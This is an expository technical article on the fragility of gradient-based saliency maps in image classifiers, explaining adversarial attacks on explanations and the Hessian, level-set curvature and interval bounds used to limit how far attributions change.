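# Curvature of a network's output and the fragility of gradient explanations

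## Gradient explanations, level sets and curvature

A gradient explanation accounts for a single prediction of a neural network by giving every input feature (every pixel, if the input is an image) a score. The score is the derivative of the network's output with respect to that feature, which measures how fast the output would change if only that feature changed a little. Laid over the image, the scores form a heat map, and a user reads the bright pixels as the ones that mattered. Any such set of scores is called an attribution, or saliency map. The method is old but still in use. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) treats gradient maps as a prominent example in computer vision.

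The weakness of gradient explanations is that a change to the image too small to notice can produce a very different explanation map, even though the network still predicts the same class. One popular account attributes this instability to how sharply the function computed by the network bends.

### The map and its relatives

Let $x$ be the input, a list of $d$ numbers. A classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest; let $g(x)$ be that highest score. Softmax then usually turns the scores into probabilities, but explanations mostly use the score before softmax, called the logit. The gradient explanation is the gradient of this score, $h(x)=\nabla g(x)$, which lists its $d$ partial derivatives. Baehrens and colleagues proposed it in 2010, and Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied it to deep networks in 2013. Since users care about the relative importance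 of pixels, researchers usually rescale the explanation, either so that the absolute values of its entries sum to one or so that the gradient has length one, which leaves only its direction.

For a linear model $g(x)=w\cdot x$, the gradient is $w$ at every input, so changing the input cannot change the explanation map. The map can be fragile only if the gradient varies with the input.

Several other attribution methods build on the gradient or replace it:

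- Gradient×Input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, which in a linear model gives that feature's exact contribution.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline input (an all-black image, say) to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between the two.
- Guided Backpropagation works backwards through the layers as an ordinary gradient computation does, but sets negative components to zero on the way.
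- Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) starts from the predicted class's output and hands "relevance" back from layer to layer by a sharing rule instead of a derivative.

### What counts as fragile

The standard formulation comes from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2019. An explanation is fragile, on their definition, if someone can produce an image that looks the same and gets the same label yet has a substantially different map. As an optimisation problem:

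$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\,I(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and the same predicted class.}$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $I$ is the rescaled map, $D$ measures how much two maps differ, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value. Only the label has to stay the same, so its score may change. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) is stricter and requires the network's whole output to stay approximately constant.

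Ghorbani and colleagues solve the problem iteratively. At each of 300 steps, they compute the direction in which each pixel should change to increase $D$, change it by a fixed amount in that direction, and clip it to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. They then keep the image with the most altered map among those that still have the original label. The choice of $D$ determines how the map changes. Their top-k attack reduces the importance of the $k$ pixels that had the most, the mass-centre attack shifts the map's centre of mass, and the targeted attack concentrates importance in a region the attacker chooses. In one targeted example, the network still predicts "trailer truck", but the map now highlights a cloud above the truck.

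There is a technical catch, and it matters for everything later. The attack follows the derivative of a map that is itself a derivative, so it needs second derivatives. Many networks apply the function ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, at each neuron. ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the corner, where it does not exist. The attack would have no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed the steps on a copy of the network with a smooth substitute, softplus, and found that the resulting images also changed the maps of the original ReLU network. In its general form softplus has a parameter $\beta$:

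$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)=\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log\!\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

As $\beta$ grows the curve hugs ReLU more tightly; the gap is widest at $z=0$, where it equals $(\log 2)/\beta$.

The literature uses several measures of similarity between two maps. Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in one map that are also among the top $k$ in the other. Spearman's rank correlation ranks all the pixels by score in each map and correlates the two rankings. The Pearson correlation coefficient (PCC) correlates the scores themselves, and a value of 1 means the maps have the same pattern. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and a value of 1 means the maps are identical. These measures can disagree badly. If a map's brightest pixels are isolated and each moves one pixel to the left, top-k overlap drops to about zero, though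 a viewer would hardly see a difference.

That matters when reading the most quoted result in Ghorbani and colleagues. They took 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, the standard image-recognition collection, and a small pre-trained network named SqueezeNet. As a baseline for their attacks, they randomly added or subtracted $\varepsilon$ at each pixel. With $\varepsilon=8$, about 3% of the usual 0-to-255 pixel range, the average overlap between the 1,000 top-ranked pixels before and after the change fell below 30%. This happened with the gradient explanation, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input. The deliberate attacks changed the explanations far more, again without changing the label or much affecting the network's confidence. Integrated Gradients was the hardest method to attack.

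The figure of under 30% is partly an effect of the measure. The appendix to the same work reports that random noise disturbed local pockets of importance but did not substantially change the global shape of the maps. So the noise test shows that gradient maps are unstable at the level of single pixels, while the evidence for large, visible changes comes from the attacks. The test also dates from 2017, early in this literature, and used a small network, so it does not measure how current models behave.

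Ghorbani and colleagues also point out that the gradient map correctly gives the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the perturbed copy, and that the two sensitivities differ. Work on this fragility therefore has to explain why the gradient of one function differs so much between two nearby points.

### Why a bending contour turns the gradient

A level set of $g$ is the set of all inputs with the same output. With only two input features, we can picture $g$ as the height of a landscape over a plane, where a level set is a contour line. The height does not change along a contour, so the rate of change of $g$ in that direction is zero. The rate of change in any direction $u$ is the dot product $\nabla g\cdot u$, and two non-zero vectors are at right angles when their dot product is zero, so the gradient is perpendicular to the contour. Likewise, with $d$ features, the level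 set $\{x: g(x)=c\}$ is a surface of $d-1$ dimensions, and the gradient is perpendicular to every direction within it.

The gradient is perpendicular to the contour, so its direction stays the same along a straight contour but turns along a bent one. For example, the function $g(x)=x_1^2+x_2^2$ is a round bowl whose contours are circles and whose gradient points straight outwards. Moving a distance $s$ along a circle of radius $r$ therefore turns the gradient by $s/r$ radians. A step of 0.05 turns it by about 0.3 degrees if the radius is 10, but by almost 29 degrees if the radius is 0.1. The turn per unit of distance, $1/r$, is the curvature of the circle.

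Ghorbani and colleagues drew much the same picture, using contours of the loss (the error that training minimises) with a sharp bend in place of a circle. A small move past the bend turns the gradient from horizontal to vertical, so nearly all the importance in the explanation shifts from one feature to the other.

In higher dimensions, a surface can bend by different amounts in different directions. A drinking straw of radius $r$ is flat along its length and has curvature $1/r$ around it. A surface's principal curvatures are the rates at which its unit normal (the perpendicular of length one) turns along its main directions of bending. A level set in $d$ dimensions has $d-1$ of them at every point, or 150,527 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Dombrowski and colleagues proved a bound on how far the gradient can turn, which depends on the largest principal curvature in absolute value.

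Principal curvatures describe a surface. The curvature of the function itself is described by the input Hessian $H$, the $d\times d$ matrix of second derivatives of the output. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the derivative for feature $i$ changes as feature $j$ changes. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the gradient changes by roughly $H\delta$. Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of such a matrix. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, so it describes the worst direction a perturbation could take. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is never smaller than the spectral norm and is often easier to use in a proof, but it can be much larger. For the identity matrix on the image just mentioned, the spectral norm is 1 and the Frobenius norm is about 388.

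The normalised curvature is the spectral norm of the input Hessian divided by the length of the gradient. In the bowl, the Hessian doubles every vector, so its spectral norm is 2, and the gradient at radius $r$ has length $2r$. The normalised curvature is therefore $1/r$, which is also the curvature of the contour. For other functions the two can differ, because the Hessian also depends on how $g$ bends across its contours, but the normalised curvature is still an upper bound on the principal curvatures of the level set.

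### Four quantities that share a name

Papers on this subject use "curvature" for at least four different things, and results about one of them do not automatically hold for another.

The curvature in the argument above is that of the level set through the input. It determines how fast the gradient changes direction as the input moves while the output stays fixed.

The graph of the output, the set of points $(x, g(x))$, is a different surface from the level set and lies in a space with one more dimension. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, work with the graph and describe the two formulations as locally equivalent in their geometric properties. That is too strong as a claim about curvature values. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, derive the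 curvature of graphs and of level sets separately, and remark that most of the earlier work they compare with never discussed the difference. In the bowl, the contour at radius 0.1 has curvature 10, while both principal curvatures of the graph are a little under 2. Nearer the bottom, the contour's curvature grows without limit and the graph's curvatures approach 2. The values differ because the level set's curvature is divided by the length of the gradient, $\|\nabla g\|$, while the graph's curvature along the contour is divided by $\sqrt{1+\|\nabla g\|^2}$, which cannot fall below 1. The two curvatures along the contour therefore nearly agree where the gradient is long and can differ greatly where it is short. Multiplying $g$ by a thousand also reshapes the graph but leaves every contour and the rescaled attribution unchanged, which is a good reason to prefer the level set when the question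 is about explanations.

The decision boundary between two classes is the set of inputs on which their scores tie. Paiton and colleagues define it as the zero level set of the difference between two logits, so the level-set formulas apply to it. But this difference is a different function from a single class's score, and the boundary passes through the input only if the two classes tie there. Their measurements come from points on the boundary, some distance from the original photographs. A sharply bent boundary at those points is relevant to how easily the prediction flips, but it is at best indirect evidence about the gradient of a single score at the photograph. The early literature tends to conflate the two. For example, Ghorbani and colleagues present their picture of bending loss contours as an illustration of complex decision boundaries.

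Finally, the training loss has curvature as a function of the network's weights. *Flatland* (2026) notes that "sharpness" in recent deep-learning work commonly refers to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of this loss. That Hessian describes curvature as the weights change and the data stay fixed, whereas the curvature relevant to an explanation is measured by changing the input with the weights fixed. The definitions don't connect these two curvatures, but Mehrpanah and colleagues argue, under assumptions about how training settles down, that a training procedure that limits one also limits the other.

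### The claim

Dombrowski and colleagues blame geometry in their title, but in their conclusion they slightly more cautiously call large curvature "one important culprit". Mehrpanah and colleagues later started from the premise that the sensitivity of gradient attributions is tied to input curvature, and *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) concludes from a single-layer model that gradient explanations are stable when the logit function has low effective curvature and its gradient varies smoothly. Put simply, the claim is that high curvature makes attributions fragile and that lowering the curvature removes the fragility.

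The theorems bound the change in the map by curvature times distance, so low curvature is enough for stability over short distances. They don't show that high curvature is enough for fragility, since a surface may bend sharply in a direction that no realistic perturbation takes. In experiments, a change to the network that lowers its curvature and steadies its maps will usually alter other things too, including accuracy, and any of these might explain the added stability. Stability alone is also easy to achieve. A linear score has no curvature and a perfectly stable map, but that map is the same for every image.

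## Bounds on attribution change from the Hessian

By a first-order Taylor expansion, a small perturbation $\delta$ changes the gradient by about $H\delta$, where $H$ is the input Hessian at $x$. This approximation is exact if $g$ is quadratic. Otherwise it leaves out the third and higher derivatives, and its error grows roughly with the square of the length of $\delta$. Ghorbani and colleagues used the approximation to explain why their attacks worked and to argue that larger images should be more fragile.

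### One neuron and the number of pixels

Their argument uses a single neuron, $g(x)=\varphi(w\cdot x)$, with weights $w$ and a smooth non-linear function $\varphi$. By the chain rule, the gradient is $\varphi'(w\cdot x)\,w$ and the Hessian is $\varphi''(w\cdot x)\,ww^\top$, where $ww^\top$ is the matrix with $w_iw_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Multiplying the Hessian by $\delta$ gives $\varphi''(w\cdot x)\,(w\cdot\delta)\,w$. To get the relative change for feature $i$, divide the $i$-th entry of this vector by the $i$-th entry of the gradient. The weight $w_i$ cancels, which leaves

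$$(w\cdot\delta)\,\frac{\varphi''(w\cdot x)}{\varphi'(w\cdot x)}.$$

An attacker who may change each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$ maximizes $w\cdot\delta$ by moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. Then $w\cdot\delta=\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and the relative change is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1\varphi''/\varphi'$.

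Suppose that $w$ has length one. If all the weight is on one feature, $\|w\|_1$ is 1. If it is spread evenly over $d$ features, each weight has magnitude $1/\sqrt d$ and $\|w\|_1$ is $\sqrt d$. That is about 55 for CIFAR-10's colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, and 388 for ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. The same change per pixel would therefore have seven times the effect on the larger image.

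The growth comes from limiting the perturbation to $\varepsilon$ per pixel, which allows $\delta$ a Euclidean length of up to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. If we fix the Euclidean length at $r$ instead, $w\cdot\delta$ cannot exceed $r$ and the dimension drops out. Ghorbani and colleagues also hold $\varphi''/\varphi'$ constant as $d$ grows, on the grounds that preprocessing and weight decay keep the lengths of $x$ and $w$ fixed. But if $x$ has a fixed length, its typical pixel value shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$, so a constant $\varepsilon$ becomes an ever larger share of that value. If $\varepsilon$ instead stays at a fixed share of the typical pixel value, such as 3%, the factor $\sqrt d$ cancels.

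Their attacks changed ImageNet maps more than CIFAR-10 maps, and they read this as support for the argument. The support is weak because they attacked SqueezeNet on ImageNet but their own convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and they compared the top 1,000 pixels on ImageNet and the top 100 on CIFAR-10.

### A large Hessian with an unchanged map

A worse problem with the one-neuron example is that its explanation never changes once the scores are rescaled to sum to one, as Ghorbani and colleagues do. The perturbation multiplies every component of the gradient by the same factor, and rescaling removes that factor. Feature $i$ therefore gets $|w_i|/\|w\|_1$ at every input where the gradient is not zero.

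For example, take $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $\varphi(z)=z^2$. The gradient is $(1.2,\,1.6)$ where $w\cdot x=1$ and $(1.8,\,2.4)$ where $w\cdot x=1.5$, so the first feature has three sevenths of the importance at both points. The level sets of $\varphi(w\cdot x)$ are flat, so the gradient is always parallel to $w$. No attack on a single neuron can therefore succeed under Ghorbani and colleagues' own definition, however large $\varphi''$ is, although they call it the simplest model open to attack.

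A network with only two neurons can have fragile gradient explanations. Let $g(x)=\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_1)+\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_2)$ with $\beta=10$. The derivative of softplus is $1/(1+e^{-\beta z})$, which is one half at $z=0$, so the two features are equally important at the origin. A step of $\delta=(0.1,\,-0.1)$ changes the gradient to about $(0.73,\,0.27)$. The Hessian at the origin is 2.5 times the identity matrix, which gives a close first-order estimate of $(0.75,\,0.25)$. With $\beta=1$, the same step would change the shares of importance only to about 52% and 48%.

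These two examples show which part of $H\delta$ matters. The component along the gradient makes the gradient longer or shorter, and rescaling removes that. The component at right angles to the gradient turns it. A bound on the total change still limits the turn. If the gradient changes by a vector of length at most $T$, and $T$ is less than $\|\nabla g(x)\|$, then the angle $\theta$ between the old and new gradients satisfies

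$$\sin\theta\le\frac{T}{\|\nabla g(x)\|}.$$

With the first-order value $T=\|H\|_2\,\|\delta\|$, where $\|H\|_2$ is the spectral norm, the right-hand side of this inequality becomes the normalised curvature times the step length. This is only an upper limit, since the single neuron's normalised curvature, $\|w\|\,|\varphi''/\varphi'|$, can be arbitrarily large while the angle stays at zero.

In the one-neuron model, the perturbation that changes the gradient most also changes the output most, so an attack on the attribution map would risk changing the prediction too. In deeper networks, the two perturbations can point in different directions. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between them for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a softplus network and describe the directions as orthogonal. This helps explain how an attack can rearrange the map without changing the predicted label.

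### Adding up the Hessian along a path

The Taylor estimate uses only the Hessian at $x$, but the Hessian may be much larger a short distance away. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020; published in *Pattern Recognition* in 2022), Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues avoid the approximation by following the gradient along a path.

Let $\gamma(t)$ be a path that runs from $x$ to $x+\delta$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, and let $\dot\gamma$ be its velocity. By the chain rule, the explanation $h=\nabla g$ changes along the path at the rate $H(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)$. Its total change is the integral of that rate:

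$$h(x+\delta)-h(x)=\int_0^1 H(\gamma(t))\,\dot\gamma(t)\,dt.$$

The length of an integral is at most the integral of the length, and a matrix cannot stretch a vector by more than the matrix's Frobenius norm. So if the Frobenius norm of the Hessian never exceeds some number $H^*$,

$$\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|\le H^*\int_0^1\|\dot\gamma(t)\|\,dt=H^*L(\gamma),$$

where $L(\gamma)$ is the length of the path. This holds for every path between the two inputs, so we may choose the shortest. A straight line gives the bound $H^*\|\delta\|$.

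Dombrowski and colleagues present this as an extension of their 2019 result, which needed a constant output, to attacks that alter the output slightly. In fact no step of the derivation uses the output at all. The bound covers perturbations that change the class score a lot, and even ones that change the label. (Bounds that use the principal curvatures of a level set do need the path to stay on that surface.)

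The bound is also easy to tighten. $H^*$ only has to bound the norm of the Hessian on the line segment between the two inputs, and the spectral norm can replace the Frobenius norm. In the two-neuron example, the change in the gradient has length 0.327, and the bound is 0.5 with the Frobenius norm and 0.354 with the spectral norm.

### A bound from the weights

To use the path bound we need a value for $H^*$, which is a maximum over all inputs. Dombrowski and colleagues derive one from the weights. Take a fully connected network with $L$ layers, whose weight matrices have Frobenius norms $a_1,\dots,a_L$, and an activation function whose first derivative never exceeds $s_1$ in size and whose second derivative never exceeds $s_2$. Then

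$$\|H\|_F\le s_2\sum_{m=1}^{L}s_1^{L+m-2}\,(a_1\cdots a_m)^2\,(a_{m+1}\cdots a_L).$$

The formula follows from differentiating the network twice. The first derivative is a product that contains each layer's weights once and the derivative of each layer's activation once. Differentiating that product gives a sum with one term per layer. In the term for layer $m$, the activation's first derivative becomes a second derivative, which contributes $s_2$. The chain rule also multiplies this term by the derivative of that activation's input, which contains the weights of layers 1 to $m$ again, so those weights appear squared and the later ones appear once.

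For softplus, $s_1=1$ and $s_2=\beta/4$. The two bounds together suggest three ways to steady an explanation:

- make the weights smaller, which weight decay does during training;
- use smoother activations, meaning softplus with a small $\beta$;
- penalise the Hessian directly.

Dombrowski and colleagues tried all three on CIFAR-10. The bound is useless for ReLU because $s_2$ grows without limit as softplus approaches ReLU. They use a separate argument for that case.

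Lowering the bound on the Hessian's norm does not necessarily lower the norm itself, and the bound is very high. Suppose a network has three layers, each with Frobenius norm 5, and $\beta=10$. The terms of the sum are $5^4=625$, $5^5=3{,}125$ and $5^6=15{,}625$. Multiplying their total by $s_2=2.5$ gives a bound of about 48,400, which would allow a step of length 0.01 to change the gradient by 484. But the same reasoning, applied to the first derivative, shows that the gradient's length cannot exceed $5^3=125$, so two gradients can never differ by more than 250. For any step longer than about 0.005, the bound therefore allows a larger change than the network can produce. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 1/255, on a scale from 0 to 1, is a step of length 0.22, for which the bound allows a change of about 10,500.

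The theorem assumes an activation after the last layer, which a logit normally does not have. Without that activation, the last term of the sum disappears and the Hessian bound falls to 9,375. A step of 0.01 may then change the gradient by up to 94, which is below the absolute limit but still three quarters of the gradient's maximum length.

The gap becomes enormous with more layers. For a CIFAR-10 network with six layers of weights, $\beta=10$ and no weight decay, Dombrowski and colleagues report a Hessian norm of about 504 and a weight norm of about 30. If every layer had norm 30, the formula would give more than $10^{16}$ even without an output activation. The comparison is rough because the network is convolutional and the formula covers the worst possible input, while the measurements come from data. The formula may still get the effect of $\beta$ about right, since the measured Hessian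 norm fell to 59 at $\beta=1$ while the weights stayed nearly as large.

Two exact identities limit what the first two predictions can mean, and one concerns $\beta$. Dombrowski and colleagues show that a softplus network with one value of $\beta$ can be converted exactly into a network with any other value. Going from $\beta=10$ to $\beta=1$ means multiplying the first layer's weights by ten, dividing the last layer's by ten and adjusting the biases. The new network gives the same output at every input, so it has the same Hessian and equally fragile explanations, even though its activations are ten times smoother. In the three-layer example without an output activation, the formula gives 9,375 for both networks. Smoother activations therefore help only if the weights don't grow to compensate. Dombrowski and colleagues found that they didn't grow this way in training, since networks trained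 from scratch with different $\beta$ ended up with similar weight norms.

The other identity concerns weight decay. Dividing the last layer's weights and bias by ten, with no activation after that layer, also divides every logit, its gradient and its Hessian by ten. The bound on the absolute change becomes ten times smaller, but the rescaled map is exactly as fragile as before. Smaller weights can make that map more stable only through the earlier layers, where they change the function's curvature relative to its slope.

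### Estimates from the Hessian of a trained network

Computing a trained network's Hessian at a given image gives far smaller numbers than multiplying weight norms. Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, multiply the Hessian's largest singular value at the image (its spectral norm) by the Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ of the perturbation. They replace ReLU with softplus, as Ghorbani and colleagues did for their attacks. For Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input, they replace the Hessian with the matrix of each attribution's derivatives.

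The result is a true bound only if the attribution is linear throughout the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the image. Under that assumption it is also tight, since a step of length $\varepsilon$ along either $v$, the top singular vector, or $-v$ reaches it. If the logits are also roughly linear nearby, requiring the predicted label to stay the same does not lower the bound. The predicted class beats the runner-up when $\delta$ is on one side of a plane, and the original image lies on that side, so at least one of the two opposite steps does too.

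Wang and Kong compared their values with more than 10 million attacks. For the CIFAR-10 tests, they trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, in six ways. Two of these, standard adversarial training and TRADES, train on perturbed images to keep predictions stable. The other four add terms meant to keep attributions stable. The table gives averages for the gradient explanation with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

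| Training method | Change under attack | Bound on change | Angle under attack | Bound on angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.44 | 0.94 | 9.2° | 14.9° |
| TRADES | 0.11 | 0.76 | 10.0° | 18.4° |
| TRADES with IGR | 0.09 | 0.31 | 6.9° | 7.4° |
| IG-NORM | 0.03 | 0.70 | 4.3° | 9.1° |
| AdvAAT | 0.30 | 1.83 | 11.2° | 20.4° |
| ART | 0.18 | 0.79 | 10.9° | 14.2° |

The average bound is between 2 and 23 times the average change that the attacks achieved. For angles, the measure that matters when a map is rescaled, the ratio is never much above 2. The two measures differ most in the IG-NORM row, which suggests that a few images with long gradients dominate its average changes. The attack was PGD, a standard iterative method designed to change predictions, so an attack aimed at the map might have come closer to the bound.

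When the limit applies to each pixel, finding the exact maximum change is NP-hard even under the linear assumption, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. The simplest workaround is to multiply the Euclidean bound by $\sqrt d$, the same factor as in the dimension argument. Wang and Kong use another bound, $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}|P_{ij}|}$ with $P=HH^\top$, which equals $\varepsilon$ times the Frobenius norm of $H$ when $P$ is diagonal. They tested it by running the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues for 200 steps. On CIFAR-10, with Integrated Gradients and a limit of 8/255 per pixel, the average bound was 1.5 to 2.1 times the average change, and no attacked map changed by more than its bound.

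The assumption of linearity is the weak point. Wang and Kong defend it by measuring the error of the linear approximation for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10. They find an error of 0.07 to 0.09 and call it negligible next to an average attribution length of 3.47. The more relevant comparison is with the change that the approximation is meant to predict, which averaged only 0.07 to 0.15 in the attacks just described.

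Up to 6.2% of the attacked Integrated Gradients maps lay outside the Euclidean bound, depending on the dataset and training method. On 5,000 ImageNet photographs the share was about 3%, and for a network with standard training the average change was 0.105 and the average bound was 0.192. The perturbations in that test were tiny. A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changes each value by about a fifteenth of one brightness step.

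To correct such cases, Wang and Kong take the step along the top singular vector, measure the actual change in attribution, and raise the bound if that change is larger than predicted. The corrected bound held in every attack they ran. But the correction tests only one direction, and the derivation doesn't rule out a worse one, so the bound remains an estimate. For the adversarially trained ImageNet network, the correction raised the average bound from 0.159 to 0.522, so for some images the linear prediction was too small by a factor of more than three.

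### Certificates from intervals

In *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) prove bounds on the gradient rather than estimating them, and do so without the Hessian. They start with a box of inputs in which every feature may vary by up to $\varepsilon$, and compute a range for each neuron's value, layer by layer. From these they get a range for the derivative of each activation. They then compute the gradient by the usual backward pass, using ranges instead of numbers. This gives a lower and an upper limit for every entry of the gradient, valid for all inputs in the box.

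Suppose a ReLU neuron receives $x_1-x_2$. If $x_1$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, the neuron's input lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so the neuron is on for all these inputs and its derivative is 1. If $x_2$ instead lies between 0.3 and 0.5, the neuron's input ranges from −0.1 to 0.3. The neuron may then be on or off, so the method has to allow any derivative from 0 to 1. When no neuron in the network can switch, the gradient has only one possible value. Each neuron that might switch can widen the gradient's range.

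Once they have the ranges, Wicker and colleagues look for the worst gradient within them. This is the gradient closest to the attacker's target if the attacker wants a particular map, or the one furthest from the original if the attacker only wants to disrupt the map. If even this gradient falls short of the threshold for a successful attack, the explanation is certified. The calculation takes about as much computation as four ordinary forward passes.

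The speed comes with loose bounds, because the method ignores how neurons depend on each other. For example, if the next layer subtracts the outputs of two identical ReLU neurons, the result is always zero, and so is its gradient. But if the neurons' input can be positive or negative, each derivative has the range 0 to 1, so the method bounds their difference only between −1 and 1.

So a missing certificate is weak evidence of fragility. For example, Wicker and colleagues could not certify the explanations of a network with standard training on PneumoniaMNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel chest X-rays, even though the network resisted their attacks well. Their attacks tried to move the importance into a small square in a corner of the image, which is easier to resist than every possible change.

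Getting useful certificates required adding the total width of the gradient's ranges to the training loss. In the main tests, on financial and medical data, only this training produced more than trivial certification, while a penalty on the Hessian did not. The training lowered accuracy by about 3% on PneumoniaMNIST, 5% on a set of skin images and 20% on a set of blood-cell images.

The added term reaches zero only if the gradient is constant over the box, so the network is linear there. On a toy problem with two features, the strongest setting produced a classifier that was linear everywhere. Part of the certified stability therefore comes from making the network behave more like a linear model, whose attribution map is trivially stable.

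Even the largest network tested was small, with two convolutional layers, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and just over half a million parameters. Wicker and colleagues report that the method cannot handle pooling or batch normalisation, both common in image networks, and that on an architecture as large as VGG16 the looseness in the bounds accumulates until they cannot certify anything. Their proofs apply to images of 28 by 28 pixels, while Wang and Kong's estimates extend to ImageNet photographs but fail for some of them.

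## Bounds from the curvature of level sets

The Hessian bounds limit every change in the gradient, including changes in length that rescaling removes. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) bound only how far the gradient turns between inputs with the same output. They deliberately require the same output because an explanation that barely changed under any small perturbation would also barely change when the perturbation sharply altered the network's confidence, and a user would want it to change in that case. They add that when an attack preserves only the label, it is unclear whether the explanation is at fault or correctly reflects a change in the network's behaviour.

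### The geodesic theorem

Let $p$ be an input, $g$ the score of its predicted class, and $S$ the level set of $g$ through $p$. Let $n(x)=\nabla g(x)/\|\nabla g(x)\|$ be the unit gradient. The geodesic distance $d_S(p,q)$ between two points of $S$ is the length of the shortest path in $S$ that connects them.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- the network uses softplus activations with parameter $\beta$;
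- the patch of $S$ that lies inside some ball around $p$ is connected;
- the gradient has length at least $c>0$ everywhere on this patch.

Then every point $q$ of the patch satisfies

$$\|n(p)-n(q)\|\;\le\;|\lambda_{\max}|\,d_S(p,q)\;\le\;\beta C\,d_S(p,q).$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the principal curvature with the largest absolute value anywhere on the patch, and $C$ is a constant that depends on the weights and on $c$.

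Softplus makes the surface smooth, so its curvature is finite. The gradient's length needs a lower limit because a gradient of length zero has no direction. The theorem also requires the patch to be connected. Suppose a level set in the plane consists of two parallel lines, 0.1 apart, which join in a hairpin bend a long way off. A ball of radius 0.2 around a point on one line contains part of the other line but not the bend, so the patch is in two pieces. The theorem then does not cover a jump from one line to the other, although the gradients there point in opposite directions. An attacker can still make that jump, because the perturbation does not have to follow the surface.

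Real attacks also keep the output only approximately fixed. When Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated ImageNet photographs, the median change in the network's output was around 0.001, so the manipulated images were close to the level set but not exactly on it.

### The proof on an example with two features

The whole proof can be followed on one small function,

$$f(x)=x_2+\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_1),$$

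with a step from $p=(-0.1,\,0.1)$ to $q=(0.1,\,0)$. Since $\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z)-\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(-z)=z$, the softplus term rises by exactly 0.1 on this step while $x_2$ falls by 0.1. The output is therefore identical at both points for every $\beta$. The gradient is $(s,1)$, where $s=1/(1+e^{-\beta x_1})$ is the slope of the softplus.

The proof starts from the previous section's layerwise bound on the Hessian, $\|H\|_F\le\beta\tilde C$, where the constant $\tilde C$ is made of weight norms. In the example, the Hessian has one non-zero entry, $\beta s(1-s)$, which is at most $\beta/4$.

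**The second fundamental form.** Next, take a direction $u$ tangent to the surface and differentiate the unit gradient along it:

$$D_u n=\frac{Hu}{\|\nabla g\|}-\frac{(n\cdot Hu)\,n}{\|\nabla g\|}.$$

The second term points along the gradient, so its dot product with any tangent direction $v$ is zero, which leaves $v\cdot D_un=(v\cdot Hu)/\|\nabla g\|$. This is the Hessian restricted to tangent directions and divided by the length of the gradient. Up to a sign convention, it is the second fundamental form, which describes how a surface bends at a point. For $\beta=10$ and $x_1=0$, the gradient $(0.5,\,1)$ has length 1.118, and the unit tangent is $u=(1,\,-0.5)/1.118$. The Hessian's only nonzero entry is 2.5, so $u\cdot Hu=2.5/1.25=2$, and the curvature is $2/1.118\approx1.79$.

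**The largest principal curvature.** The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of the second fundamental form, and the root of the sum of their squares is its Frobenius norm. That norm is at most $\beta\tilde C/c$, so no single curvature can exceed this value, and $C=\tilde C/c$. This step can give away a lot, since a Frobenius norm may be far larger than the largest eigenvalue. A level set in the plane has only one principal curvature, which in the example is

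$$\lambda=\frac{\beta s(1-s)}{(1+s^2)^{3/2}}.$$

It peaks at $\beta/(3\sqrt3)\approx0.19\beta$, just to the left of $x_1=0$.

The last step is to apply the previous section's path argument to the unit gradient along a path that stays on the surface. The unit gradient changes by at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ per unit of distance, so its total change between two points is at most $|\lambda_{\max}|$ times the length of the shortest such path between them.

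For the example, the numbers are as follows.

| $\beta$ | Turn of the gradient | Change in unit gradient | Largest curvature on the path | Path length | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3° | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.224 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 21° | 0.37 | 1.92 | 0.225 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 45° | 0.77 | 19.2 | 0.238 | 4.6 |

The first feature's share of importance rises from 32% to 34% when $\beta=1$, from 21% to 42% when $\beta=10$, and from almost nothing to half when $\beta=100$. The bound is close to the actual difference for the two smoother functions. For $\beta=100$ it is uninformative, because two unit vectors cannot differ by more than 2.

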